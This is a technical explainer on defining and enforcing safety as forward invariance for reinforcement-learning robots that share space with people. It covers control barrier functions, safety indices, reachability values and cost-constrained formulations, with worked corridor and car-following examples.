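# Safety as forward invariance in reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction

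## What does it mean for a learning robot to be safe at all times?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning concerned with machines that must learn a task by trial and error without doing harm in the process. Suppose a delivery robot rolls down a corridor towards a person walking the other way, and its designer has ruled that the two must never be less than half a metre apart. In the strict sense, the robot is safe only if the gap is at least half a metre now and at every later moment. Looser definitions would allow the robot to break the rule rarely, or to break it as long as the breaches add up to little over a whole day.

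The strict sense has a short mathematical form. Let x_t stand for the positions and velocities of robot and person at time t, and let h(x_t) be the gap between them minus half a metre. The function h is positive while there is room to spare, zero at the limit and negative once the robot is too close. A real task usually has several such limits, each with its own function h_1, h_2 and so on, and the robot is safe at all times if

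h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 for every constraint i and every time t ≥ t_0,

where t_0 is the moment at which the robot starts. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, use this definition for tasks in which a learning robot shares its space with people.

### Robot and person as one system

A robot that learns by reinforcement tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Researchers describe this with a *Markov decision process*. The *state* x describes the situation at one moment, and the *action* u is what the robot does next, such as a command to its motors. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. The *reward* is the score. The *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that picks an action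 in each state, and it is the only part that learning changes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The present state must therefore include more than distance. A robot that knows only that a person is two metres away cannot tell whether the gap is about to grow or shrink, so it also needs the person's velocity. The *joint state* describes the robot and the people together. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, write it as x = (x_R, x_H), where x_R describes the robot and x_H the people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot to cross a crowd and described each person by position, velocity and radius. They left out where each person meant to go, which a robot cannot observe.

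The robot also doesn't control all of the state it has to keep safe. In Gonzales and colleagues' equations, the robot and the people each supply an input, u_R and u_H, and the robot chooses only u_R. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the robot as the "endogenous" part of the system and the human as an "exogenous input".

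The simulated task on which Zhao and colleagues tried their method makes this concrete. Five cars follow one another along a straight road. The fourth is the robot, and formulas stand in for the human drivers of the other four. The joint state has ten numbers, a position p and a velocity v for each car. The action is a single number, the robot car's acceleration, which the policy sets afresh every 0.02 seconds. There are two constraints, with δ as the smallest permitted distance between cars:

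h_1(x) = p_3 − p_4 − δ (the robot keeps its distance from the car in front)

h_2(x) = p_4 − p_5 − δ (the robot keeps its distance from the car behind)

Each function compares the robot's position with that of a car it does not control, so either value can fall even if the robot's behavior doesn't change.

### The safe set and forward invariance

The *specified safe set* consists of the joint states x that the designer declares acceptable, those with h_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i. A *violation* is a time step at which the joint state is outside this set. A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it at all later times. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the mathematical tools for keeping a system inside such a set, defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant.

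Control engineers use the definition widely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies it to an F-16 jet, and *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a quadcopter that learns by reinforcement. Researchers in human-robot interaction also used it years before Zhao and colleagues did. The "safety principle" in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) is that the robot's input must keep the joint safe set invariant for almost all human behaviour.

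The definition is strict because it applies at every time step. A robot that acts every 0.02 seconds goes through 180,000 time steps in an hour. If its state is outside the safe set at just one of them, the robot has failed to meet the definition, even though it was in the set more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Keeping extra distance at other moments does not make up for the lapse.

The definition also covers every starting state in the set. Suppose the robot and the person in the corridor are exactly half a metre apart and closing at two metres per second. This state satisfies the designer's rule, since h = 0. An instant later the gap is smaller whatever the robot does, because no motor can reverse a heavy machine instantly. So the set "at least half a metre apart", with no limit on speed, is not forward invariant under any policy. *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a journal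 article that grew out of the earlier work, calls a state *irrecoverable* if it lies outside the violating region but every policy leaves some chance of a later violation. The article counts such states as unsafe even before any violation occurs.

Forward invariance is a property of a set under a particular policy. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes it from controlled invariance, which means that a suitable controller exists. The distinction matters for a learning robot because each policy update changes the combined system of robot and surroundings, so a set that was forward invariant before the update may not be afterward.

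Zhao and colleagues use a narrower definition of safety than the textbook one, checking safety only at each time step and not in between. If a robot and a person approach each other at a combined speed of two metres per second, they come four centimetres closer during a step of 0.02 seconds, so a state that passes one check can become unsafe before the next. Gonzales and colleagues add a safety margin that grows with the length of the step. If the person's action is known, this margin is large enough that a choice that is safe at one check keeps the robot safe until the next.

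The other difference is where the robot may start. Zhao and colleagues consider only starting states that lie in both the safe set and a given set of initial states. A policy can meet this condition even if the safe set is not forward invariant, as long as the robot never reaches the states from which it would leave the set. If the rules of motion do not change over time, the states the robot passes through from all permitted starts form a smaller forward-invariant set inside the safe set, because no trajectory leaves them. An engineer who relies on this weaker condition has to make sure that the robot starts where the analysis assumes.

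### Staying safe and reaching the goal

A robot is there to do something, and safety as defined so far has no goal in it. Zhao and colleagues therefore pose what they call the "Safe and Stable Control Problem". Given a goal state x_desired inside the safe set, find a policy with two properties:

1. *Safety.* From every permitted start, h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 for every i at every time step t ≥ t_0.
2. *Stability.* The expected distance to the goal, E‖x_{t+1} − x_desired‖, tends to zero as t grows without limit.

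The goal can be a distance rather than a place. In the car task, it is a gap of about 9.5 units between the robot and the car in front.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted the problem from the "Robust Safe Control Problem" in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 version is stricter in requiring both properties to hold for every value of uncertain physical quantities such as mass and friction, which the 2025 version does not. It is looser in letting the system settle within a small tolerance of the goal and in allowing trajectories to enter a layer of states between "safe" and "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues also consider only tasks for which at least one policy leads from start to goal without a violation.

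Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety and *liveness* to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Safety means that "bad" things do not happen, and liveness means that "good" things eventually do. Reaching a goal in the limit is a liveness property. A controller can easily have one property without the other. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives two trivial examples, a controller that never moves and one that drives at full speed towards the goal and ignores every obstacle. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that a robot can "typically" stay safe by remaining at rest forever.

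A stationary robot is safe in an empty warehouse aisle, but it may not be safe around people, who move even when the robot does not. In the five-car task, stopping is dangerous because the formula for the fifth driver uses a cruising speed and the distance to the third car, but does not include the robot car between them. If the robot car stops while the traffic ahead drives on, the fifth car keeps coming and h_2 falls below zero, which violates the robot's constraint.

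A single time step outside the safe set proves that a policy is unsafe, but no finite run can prove that a policy fails to reach its goal in the limit, because the robot might still arrive later. Stability in this sense also describes an average over possible runs, while safety must hold in each run. A policy that does well on average can therefore be stable and still leave the safe set in some runs.

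### What "human-aligned" means here

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to values. For example, the Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop, held in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024, announced its subject as safe learning systems "aligned with human values". Zhao and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They call a task *human-aligned* if people are present and "human safety is paramount". Their mathematics includes distances, with limits chosen by a designer, but no term for what people want or would approve of. A robot could therefore satisfy the definition while doing a job nobody wanted, as long as it kept clear of everyone.

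The paper's history supports the reading that "human-aligned" describes where the robot works. The first version of *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2024), posted four months earlier, defined safety and stability for "the RL system" in general, and its abstract did not mention people. The phrase "human-aligned tasks" first appeared in the May revision, which a workshop on human-aligned reinforcement learning had accepted. The 2025 journal article dropped the phrase from its title and abstract.

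### Three strengths of requirement

After choosing h, a designer still has to decide how strictly to enforce the constraint. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels. At the weakest, training encourages the robot to respect the constraint, for instance with a penalty that lowers its score whenever h_i(x_t) < 0. At the middle level, h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 holds at each time step with at least a stated probability, such as 0.99. At the strongest, h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 holds at every time step. Brunke and colleagues place limits on expected total cost at the weakest level. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a well-chosen cost limit can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

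The crowd-crossing robot of Chen and colleagues was encouraged to be safe through its rewards. It earned 1 for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for a collision and lost a smaller amount for passing uncomfortably close. Rewards also shrank with delay, by a tenth per second for a robot whose preferred speed is one metre per second. If we ignore the penalty for close passes and assume that a collision ends the run at about the time the robot would have arrived, a short cut that saves one second has a higher expected score than a perfectly safe path if the chance of hitting someone is below 8 per cent.

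The trained robot did much better than that worst case. One version reached its goal in all 500 test runs among simulated people who ignored it. But that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, and a good test record at the weakest level does not guarantee safety at the strongest.

How strictly a robot must enforce safety depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a range from strict forward invariance to penalties for violations. It recommends strict enforcement where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a road collision, and more lenient enforcement for exploration in simulation or for recoverable errors, such as slightly excessive speed. Strict enforcement requires an accurate model of how the system moves, and it makes the robot more cautious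 than it needs to be.

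## When can a robot stay inside a safe set?

As the corridor example showed, a robot cannot always stay in a safe set that limits distance but not speed. The extra room it needs depends on its speed and how hard it can brake. Suppose the person now stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at 2 m/s. The designer still requires a gap of at least 0.5 m, and the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s².

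When the gap is 1.2 m, the state is inside the safe set with 0.7 m to spare. But a robot that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which here is 1.0 m. Even if the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks to 0.2 m. The robot passes the half-metre limit after about 0.45 seconds, still moving at 1.1 m/s.

To stop in time, the robot needs a gap d that exceeds its stopping distance by at least half a metre. At full braking the stopping distance is v²/4, so the condition is

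d − v²/4 ≥ 0.5.

At 1 m/s the robot needs a gap of 0.75 m, and at 2 m/s it needs 1.5 m. The states that meet this condition form a *controlled-invariant set*: from each of them, some allowed control keeps the system inside for ever. In the corridor, that control is to brake fully and then stay put. No larger controlled-invariant set of approaching states fits inside the designer's set, because from any other state even full braking leaves the robot too close. (A robot that is backing away needs only the original half-metre.)

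Work on human-robot interaction therefore often promises less than the designer asked for. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) ensures forward invariance only for a subset of a "user-defined safe set". Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do the same. (They are a different team from the one that defined human-aligned tasks.)

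### Nagumo's condition

Stopping distances settle the matter only in simple cases. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a general test in 1942. A system that moves continuously cannot leave a set without crossing its edge, so it is enough to look at the edge. At every point there, the motion must point inwards or along the edge. For a set of the form h(x) ≥ 0, the condition is

ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0,

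where the dot means the rate of change over time. In the modern version that Ames and colleagues give, the set is forward invariant if and only if this holds, provided that the gradient of h is not zero on the edge. The proviso matters. The function (d − 0.5)³ describes the same set as d − 0.5, but at the edge its rate of change is zero however fast the robot is moving, so a robot driving straight through the limit would pass the test.

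Nagumo's paper, translated in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), distinguishes sets in which at least one solution can remain from sets in which every solution must remain. The two can differ when an equation of motion has several solutions from the same start. For example, if ẋ = √|x| and the set is x ≤ 0, the speed at the edge is zero, so the test succeeds, and one solution stays at zero. But x = t²/4 also solves the equation, and it leaves the set at once. Nagumo ruled out such cases by limiting how sharply the motion may change from one point to the next. Modern theorems do so by assuming that the policy is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a small change in the state produces at most a proportionally small change in the action. A policy that jumps from full throttle to full braking at some threshold violates this assumption.

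In the corridor, we can apply the test to two functions:

h_gap(x) = d − 0.5

h_brake(x) = d − v²/4 − 0.5

The rate of change of h_gap is −v, which is negative whenever the robot is approaching and does not depend on the braking rate a. The designer's set therefore fails the test however hard the robot brakes. The rate of change of h_brake is v(a/2 − 1), which is zero at full braking and negative at anything less. The smaller set passes, but an approaching robot at its edge must brake fully to stay inside.

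### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

In the 2000s, researchers trying to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches arrived at a similar idea, the *barrier certificate*. With the sign convention used here, it is a function that is at least zero at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and never decreasing along a trajectory. Finding such a function proves, without simulation, that no trajectory from a permitted starting state can reach an unsafe state.

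A certificate checks a system whose policy is already fixed. A *control barrier function* (CBF) helps to choose the actions. An early version required that in every safe state some action should satisfy ḣ ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues consider this stronger than necessary, and it's easy to see why. A robot that obeyed it could never give up any of its margin, so it could not approach a person even from five metres away. Their version requires that in every state some allowed action u satisfies

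ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge this is Nagumo's condition. Further in, it lets h fall, but more slowly as h gets smaller. With the simplest choice, α(h) = κh for a positive constant κ, the margin at time t is at least h(x_0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero if the robot starts with some margin.

With h_brake and κ equal to 1 per second, the condition for a robot moving at 2 m/s becomes a ≥ 2 − h_brake. The robot may coast at a gap of 3.5 m, must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 2.5 m, and must brake fully at 1.5 m.

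Any Lipschitz policy that satisfies the CBF condition keeps the set forward invariant. Conversely, if some control law can keep the system in a closed and bounded set, then h satisfies the CBF condition on that set for some α.

Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also helps in practice when noise pushes the system out of the set. There h is negative, and the condition forces h to rise until the system is back inside. But this works only if the actuators are strong enough. In the state with a gap of 1.2 m, where h_brake is −0.3, the condition with κ = 1 requires braking at 2.3 m/s², which is more than the corridor robot can produce.

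### The condition in discrete time

A learning robot usually acts in steps. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use a version of the condition for time steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_k), with η between 0 and 1.

The robot may use up at most a fraction η of its remaining margin in one step. If η is 0 the margin can never shrink, and if η is 1 the robot only has to be inside the set at the next step.

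Forward invariance follows by induction. Suppose the robot starts in the set, so h(x_0) ≥ 0. If h(x_k) ≥ 0 at some step k, then (1 − η)h(x_k) ≥ 0 because 1 − η ≥ 0. The condition makes h(x_{k+1}) at least as large as this product, so the robot is also in the set at step k + 1, and therefore at every later step. Applying the condition repeatedly from the first step also gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − η)^k h(x_0). With η = 0.1, at least about 35 per cent of the original margin is left after ten steps.

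### Why a limit on distance needs an extra condition

The corridor robot's action sets its braking rate a. Differentiating the gap once gives −v, which the present action cannot change, and differentiating it again gives a. The number of differentiations needed for the action to appear is the *relative degree*, so a limit on distance has relative degree two for this robot. A CBF condition on h_gap cannot help choose an action, because in any given state it either holds for all actions or fails for all of them.

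The remedy is to put a condition on the second derivative. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions-based Semi-Definite Programs (CBF-SDPs)*, consider a robot that has to keep a person's position within a given region. The robot's control does not appear in ḣ, so they require

ḧ + αḣ + βh ≥ 0

for suitable constants α and β. Ames and colleagues show how to choose such constants. Take two positive numbers p_1 and p_2, and set α = p_1 + p_2 and β = p_1p_2. If we define ν = ḣ + p_1h, the requirement becomes ν̇ ≥ −p_2ν. This is an ordinary CBF condition for ν, so if ν starts at zero or above, it stays there. But ν ≥ 0 means ḣ ≥ −p_1h, which is an ordinary CBF condition for h. So h also stays at zero or above, if it starts there.

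The argument holds only if h ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0 at the start. The forward-invariant set therefore consists of the states that meet both conditions, and it is smaller than the designer's set. In the corridor, ν ≥ 0 means v ≤ p_1(d − 0.5), a speed limit proportional to the spare distance.

A larger p_1 gives a larger set but requires stronger brakes. A robot moving exactly at this speed limit must be able to brake at a ≥ p_1v. With a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes of 2 m/s², it can do this at every speed only if p_1 is at most 1 per second. With p_1 = 1, the robot needs a gap of 2.5 m at top speed, 1 m more than its stopping distance requires. For the set to include the state with a gap of 1.2 m at 2 m/s, p_1 would have to be at least 2.86, and the robot would have to brake at 5.7 m/s².

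### The safety index

Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka developed a closely related method specifically for human-robot interaction in "Control in a Safe Set" (2014). They give each joint state a score, the *safety index*, that combines the distance between robot and person with the rate at which the distance is changing. Their index φ is zero or below in acceptable states, so s = −φ has the sign used here. Its general form is

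s = h* + k_1ḣ + k_2ḧ + …,

where h* describes the same set as h. The sum includes enough derivatives for the robot's control to appear in ṡ, and the roots of the polynomial 1 + k_1z + k_2z² + … must be real and negative, so that the system does not overshoot the original limit.

According to the 2014 theorem, as Zhao, He and colleagues restate it, if the robot always chooses a control with ṡ ≥ 0 when s = 0, the states that satisfy both s ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 form a forward-invariant set. If the control is unlimited, such a choice always exists. With one derivative and h* = h, the index is h + kḣ, a constant multiple of the function ν from above with p_1 = 1/k. Both methods then keep the robot in the same set of states.

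Control barrier functions (CBFs) and Liu and Tomizuka's *safe set algorithm* differ in when they restrict the robot. The safe set algorithm does not restrict it while s is positive, and makes s rise at a minimum rate once s reaches zero. A CBF restricts it everywhere in the set, gently at first and more tightly near the edge. Otherwise the methods are closely related. *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the safe set algorithm as "CBF-style", and *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) derives both methods, along with two older ones, from one framework. Wei and Liu compared the methods on a range of simulated problems, then tuned the framework's parameters to obtain a new variant, which had the best safety and efficiency in the vast majority of tests.

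*Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2018) defines a safety index for a robot arm. With its sign reversed, the index is s = d² + kḋ − D, where d is the distance from a person's hand to the nearest point of the arm and D is slightly more than the square of the minimum distance. In one experiment, a motion sensor tracked a person who watched a simulated arm on a screen. The arm had to hold its position while staying at least 0.2 m from the person. The distance was below this limit from about time step 30 to time step 110 with the safety controller off, but never with it on. Because the index also falls when the distance is shrinking quickly, the controller began to move the arm at step 22, 0.8 seconds before the violation would have started.

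The choice of index can make a robot much more cautious than its brakes require. Zhao, He and colleagues give a design rule for indices of the form s = d^n + kḋ − d_min^n − σ, where σ is a small positive margin. If we neglect σ, a robot with top speed v_max and maximum braking a_max always has a safe control if

n(d_min^n + kv_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a_max / v_max.

For the corridor robot, the rule gives k ≥ 1 when n = 1 and k ≥ 8.13 when n = 2. The table compares the smallest gaps that result.

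| Set | Smallest gap at 1 m/s | Smallest gap at 2 m/s | Can the robot stay in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's set, d ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | No |
| Largest controlled-invariant set | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | Yes |
| Safety index with n = 1, k = 1 | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | Yes |
| Safety index with n = 2, k = 8.13 | 2.9 m | 4.1 m | Yes |

The last three sets all keep the person safe, but the squared index keeps the robot more than 4 m away when 1.5 m would be enough. The square of the distance changes faster the further away the robot is, so the speed term needs a much larger weight to compensate.

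### The reachability value

The *reachability value* of a state is the best achievable minimum of h over all future time:

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of h(x_t) ], starting from x.

For each policy, we find the moment when the robot is closest to a violation, or furthest into one. Then we choose the policy whose worst moment is least bad. The formula does not discount the future, so a violation an hour from now counts as much as one in the next second.

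In the corridor, the best policy is to brake fully. From 2 m/s, this shrinks a 1.2 m gap to 0.2 m, so V = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A negative value means that no policy can prevent a violation, and its magnitude is the size of the violation under the best policy, here 30 cm. For every approaching state, V equals h_brake, so the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest controlled-invariant set inside the designer's set.

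V is hard to compute because its definition compares all possible policies from every state. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, computed the corresponding set for a robot moving in two dimensions, whose state has two positions and two velocities. They describe the approach as requiring too much computation to use in real time when a system has many state variables.

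Ames and colleagues describe a substitute for V that takes less computation. An engineer chooses one emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and takes the lowest value of h along it. This value can't exceed V, because V is the best over all policies. Every state where it is zero or above is therefore recoverable, though the method may miss other recoverable states. If the corridor robot's manoeuvre is a gentle stop at 1 m/s², the method requires a gap of 2.5 m when the robot is moving at 2 m/s.

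In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) simulate the manoeuvre for a limited time T, because a computer cannot simulate it forever. They require the robot to end in a smaller set, where the manoeuvre is certain to keep it. For the corridor robot, that smaller set could consist of standing still at least half a metre away, and T need not be longer than the one second the robot takes to stop.

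### When no safe action exists

A CBF condition determines which actions are acceptable, but it may rule out every action the robot can take. The 2014 theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited control. Liu and Tomizuka's later *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* also requires that, at the edge of the safe set, some control within the robot's limits can push the safety index back towards safety, given a bound on how the person moves.

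Real industrial arms also have limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022) address these in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots Using Jerk-Based Safe Set Algorithm*. They point out that only requiring the next state to respect the distance limit may leave no feasible control, so their index includes the speed and acceleration at which the distance changes. They sampled states at the edge of the safe set and found that each had a suitable control. This is good evidence but not a proof, since a state they did not sample could still lack one.

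Constraints can also conflict. Suppose two people are standing side by side ahead of the robot, which is too close to stop and has too little room to pass between them. The robot could avoid the person on the left by steering right, or the person on the right by steering left, but no action satisfies both constraints. The five-car task has a similar conflict, since the robot car may have to brake for the car in front and keep its speed for the car behind.

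The proofs often exclude such cases by assumption. Zhao, He and colleagues assume that at most one obstacle is critical at any time, as do Liu, Chen and Liu. This is plausible for an arm that works with one person, but much less so for a robot in a crowd.

The robot's software has to output an action even when none satisfies the condition. Cheng and colleagues therefore relax the condition to h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_k) − ε and penalize ε heavily enough that the software uses it only when necessary. If ε never exceeds some ε_max, adding ε_max/η to both sides gives the original condition for h + ε_max/η. The same induction then proves only that the robot stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε_max/η. With η = 0.1, a relaxation of one centimetre per step allows the robot to come up to ten centimetres closer than the designer permits.

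### Between one check and the next

The induction covers only the time steps, not the time between them. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a standing person, but drives past at 2 m/s on a straight line that comes within 0.4 m of them. The robot is too close for 0.6 m of the path, or 0.3 seconds. If it checks its state every half second, the whole violation can fall between two checks. At 50 checks per second, a straight pass at the same speed can go undetected only if it breaks the limit by less than half a millimetre.

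A late reaction is more serious. Suppose the robot is approaching at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.51 m, one centimetre more than it needs. A rule that restricts the robot only at the edge of the safe set lets it continue at that speed. If the next check comes 0.1 seconds later, the gap is 1.31 m, and even full braking leaves a final gap of only 0.31 m. Even with checks every 0.02 seconds, the robot would come three centimetres too close.

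Liu, Chen and Liu ignore the difference between continuous and discrete time because they consider it negligible when the steps are short. Their arm receives 125 position commands per second. Zhao, He and colleagues made the same assumption in an earlier version of their method, but the 2024 version accounts for the step length and tests the state an action would lead to.

The robot can also check the whole path. In *model predictive shielding*, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues review, the robot carries out its planned action only if the predicted motion until the next check and the emergency manoeuvre after it both stay entirely in the safe set. However, a computer usually checks only a finite number of points. Janwani and colleagues, for example, replace the continuous range of times along their manoeuvre with a finite list. Engineers who do this still need a margin for the time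 between the points, based on how fast h can fall.

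## How do cost-based definitions of safety differ?

Control barrier functions restrict the states that a robot may enter, whereas most research on safe reinforcement learning assigns a *cost* to unsafe behaviour and limits that cost. In the simplest case, the cost c_t at time step t is 1 if the joint state is outside the specified safe set and 0 if it is inside, so the total cost of a run is the number of violations.

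The simplest way to use a cost is as a penalty. The robot learns to maximise

E[ Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t, E is the average over possible runs, and λ is the price that the designer puts on one unit of cost. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The crowd-crossing robot from earlier learned from a penalty of this kind. Nothing in the formula caps the number of violations, so a short cut that earns enough reward is worth the price.

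A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps cost and reward apart. The designer sets a budget B, and the robot solves

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ B.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory. A designer can also set several budgets, one for each kind of harm.

In *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) objected that a limit on expected total cost can be met even when violations occur at particular time steps. They instead required h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step.

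### Seven limits and two policies

A budget is only one way to limit cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven. An example shows how much they differ. Suppose a robot works in episodes of 1,000 steps, each 0.02 seconds long, and every step in contact with a person costs 1. Consider two policies:

- *Brushing.* In every episode, the robot touches a person for one step, at a random moment.
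- *Pinning.* In 99 per cent of episodes, the robot touches nobody. In the other 1 per cent, it presses against a person for 100 steps (two seconds), starting at step 500.

The table applies all seven limits without discounting. The budget is 1, the permitted chance of a violation is 5 per cent, and the limit on expected cost at each step is 0.01. The last row permits contact only during the first 50 steps, as in a planned handover.

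| Limit | Formula | Brushing | Pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected total cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Expected number of unsafe steps | E[Σ γ^t 1{x_t unsafe}] ≤ 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Chance constraint on the whole run | P(x_t unsafe at some t) ≤ 0.05 | Fails | Passes |
| 4. Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ 0.01 for every t | Passes | Passes |
| 5. Almost-sure total cost | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ 1) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
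| 6. Almost-sure cost at each step | P(c_t ≤ 0) = 1 for every t | Fails | Fails |
| 7. Almost-sure cost at each step, with a limit that changes over time | P(c_t ≤ b_t) = 1 for every t | Fails | Fails |

Both policies have an expected total cost of exactly 1, since 100 steps of contact in 1 per cent of episodes average out at one step per episode. Both therefore meet the budget, although neither keeps the safe set forward invariant. (The first two limits coincide here because the cost simply counts unsafe steps. In general, the cost in the first can also depend on the action or on how severe the violation is.)

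The chance constraint and the almost-sure total give opposite results. Under a chance constraint, the duration of a violation doesn't matter, so two seconds of pressure count the same as a brief touch. An almost-sure total allows any number of episodes to contain a violation, as long as each episode stays within the limit.

The fourth limit applies at every step, but it still averages over runs. The brushing policy passes because the moment of contact is random, which makes the expected cost 0.001 at each step. If the robot always touched the person at step 200, the expected cost at that step would be 1 and the policy would fail, even though the person would be no worse off.

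The sixth limit, with a threshold of zero, comes closest to forward invariance because it requires safety at every step with probability one. But it covers only runs from the starting states that the robot encounters, whereas forward invariance covers every state in the set.

### What discounting does to a late injury

Researchers usually discount costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a contact that lasts from step 500 to step 599 contributes

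0.99^500 × (1 − 0.99^100) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.42

to the total. The same contact at the start of the episode would contribute 63. A robot that pinned someone for two seconds in *every* episode, always from step 500, would therefore meet a discounted budget of 1 with room to spare. So would a robot that touched someone at step 459, about nine seconds into the run, and never let go.

Discounting makes sense for rewards if the designer prefers the robot to finish sooner. It is harder to justify for injuries, since a person hurt after ten seconds is hurt as badly as one hurt immediately. Some researchers discount costs when they define safety but not when they measure it. For example, *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines its budget with a discount factor of 0.998 but, during training, compares that budget with the undiscounted cost of an episode.

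### From one limit to another

If the expected cost is at most b at each step, the expected discounted total is at most b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ). A policy that meets the per-step limit therefore also meets the budget B for the total if b ≤ (1 − γ)B.

Zhou and colleagues derive this condition for a simulated robot arm and hand that learned under both a budget of 35 and a per-step limit of 1. The per-step limit would have guaranteed staying within the budget only if it were 0.07 or lower, so the robot needed both limits.

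A robot can meet a budget on total cost and still violate a per-step limit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the per-step limit and kept the budget, the robot still controlled its total cost but generally spent more of its time in violation. Brief violations add little to the total, so the budget did little to discourage them.

Zhou and colleagues' per-step limit is also stricter than the one in the fourth row of the table. They add the highest cost so far to the state and limit the expected value of the highest cost in the run. Under the brushing policy, the expected cost is 0.001 at each step, but the highest cost in every run is 1. If costs can only be 0 or 1, the expected highest cost is the probability of at least one violation, so the limit becomes a chance constraint. Zhou and colleagues use graded costs, and in training they compare the limit with the 95th percentile of the episodes'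 highest costs, so one episode in twenty can exceed it without triggering a correction.

Expected violations and the chance of any violation are linked by the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one event is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(x_t unsafe at some t) ≤ Σ P(x_t unsafe) = E[number of violations].

An undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected violations per episode guarantees that at most 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation. A budget of 1 gives no useful guarantee, because it only limits that share to 100 per cent. A low chance of violation also doesn't ensure a low expected number of violations. With 1,000 steps per episode, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of a violation in each episode could have up to ten expected violations per episode.

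Discounting makes the bound much weaker. At γ = 0.99, a violation at the last of 1,000 steps counts about 1/23,000 as much as one at the first. To guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation, the designer would need a discounted budget of about 0.0000004.

Wachi and colleagues present the union bound as a link between the third and fourth limits, but their proof concerns the second, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The link between the third and fourth also holds if the per-step limits on the probability of a violation add up to no more than the probability permitted for the whole run.

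### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A robot can also carry its budget with it. Let η_t be the budget that remains at step t, with η_0 = B and

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ.

Because costs are never negative, a robot that exceeds the budget B cannot get back under it. The total cost is therefore within B exactly when the remaining budget, η, never falls below zero. If the designer adds η to the joint state, the fifth limit becomes a condition on the state at every step, η_t ≥ 0, which has the same form as h(x_t) ≥ 0. The methods for forward invariance then apply in principle, but the set they keep invariant is the set of states within budget, which can include states where the robot is touching someone.

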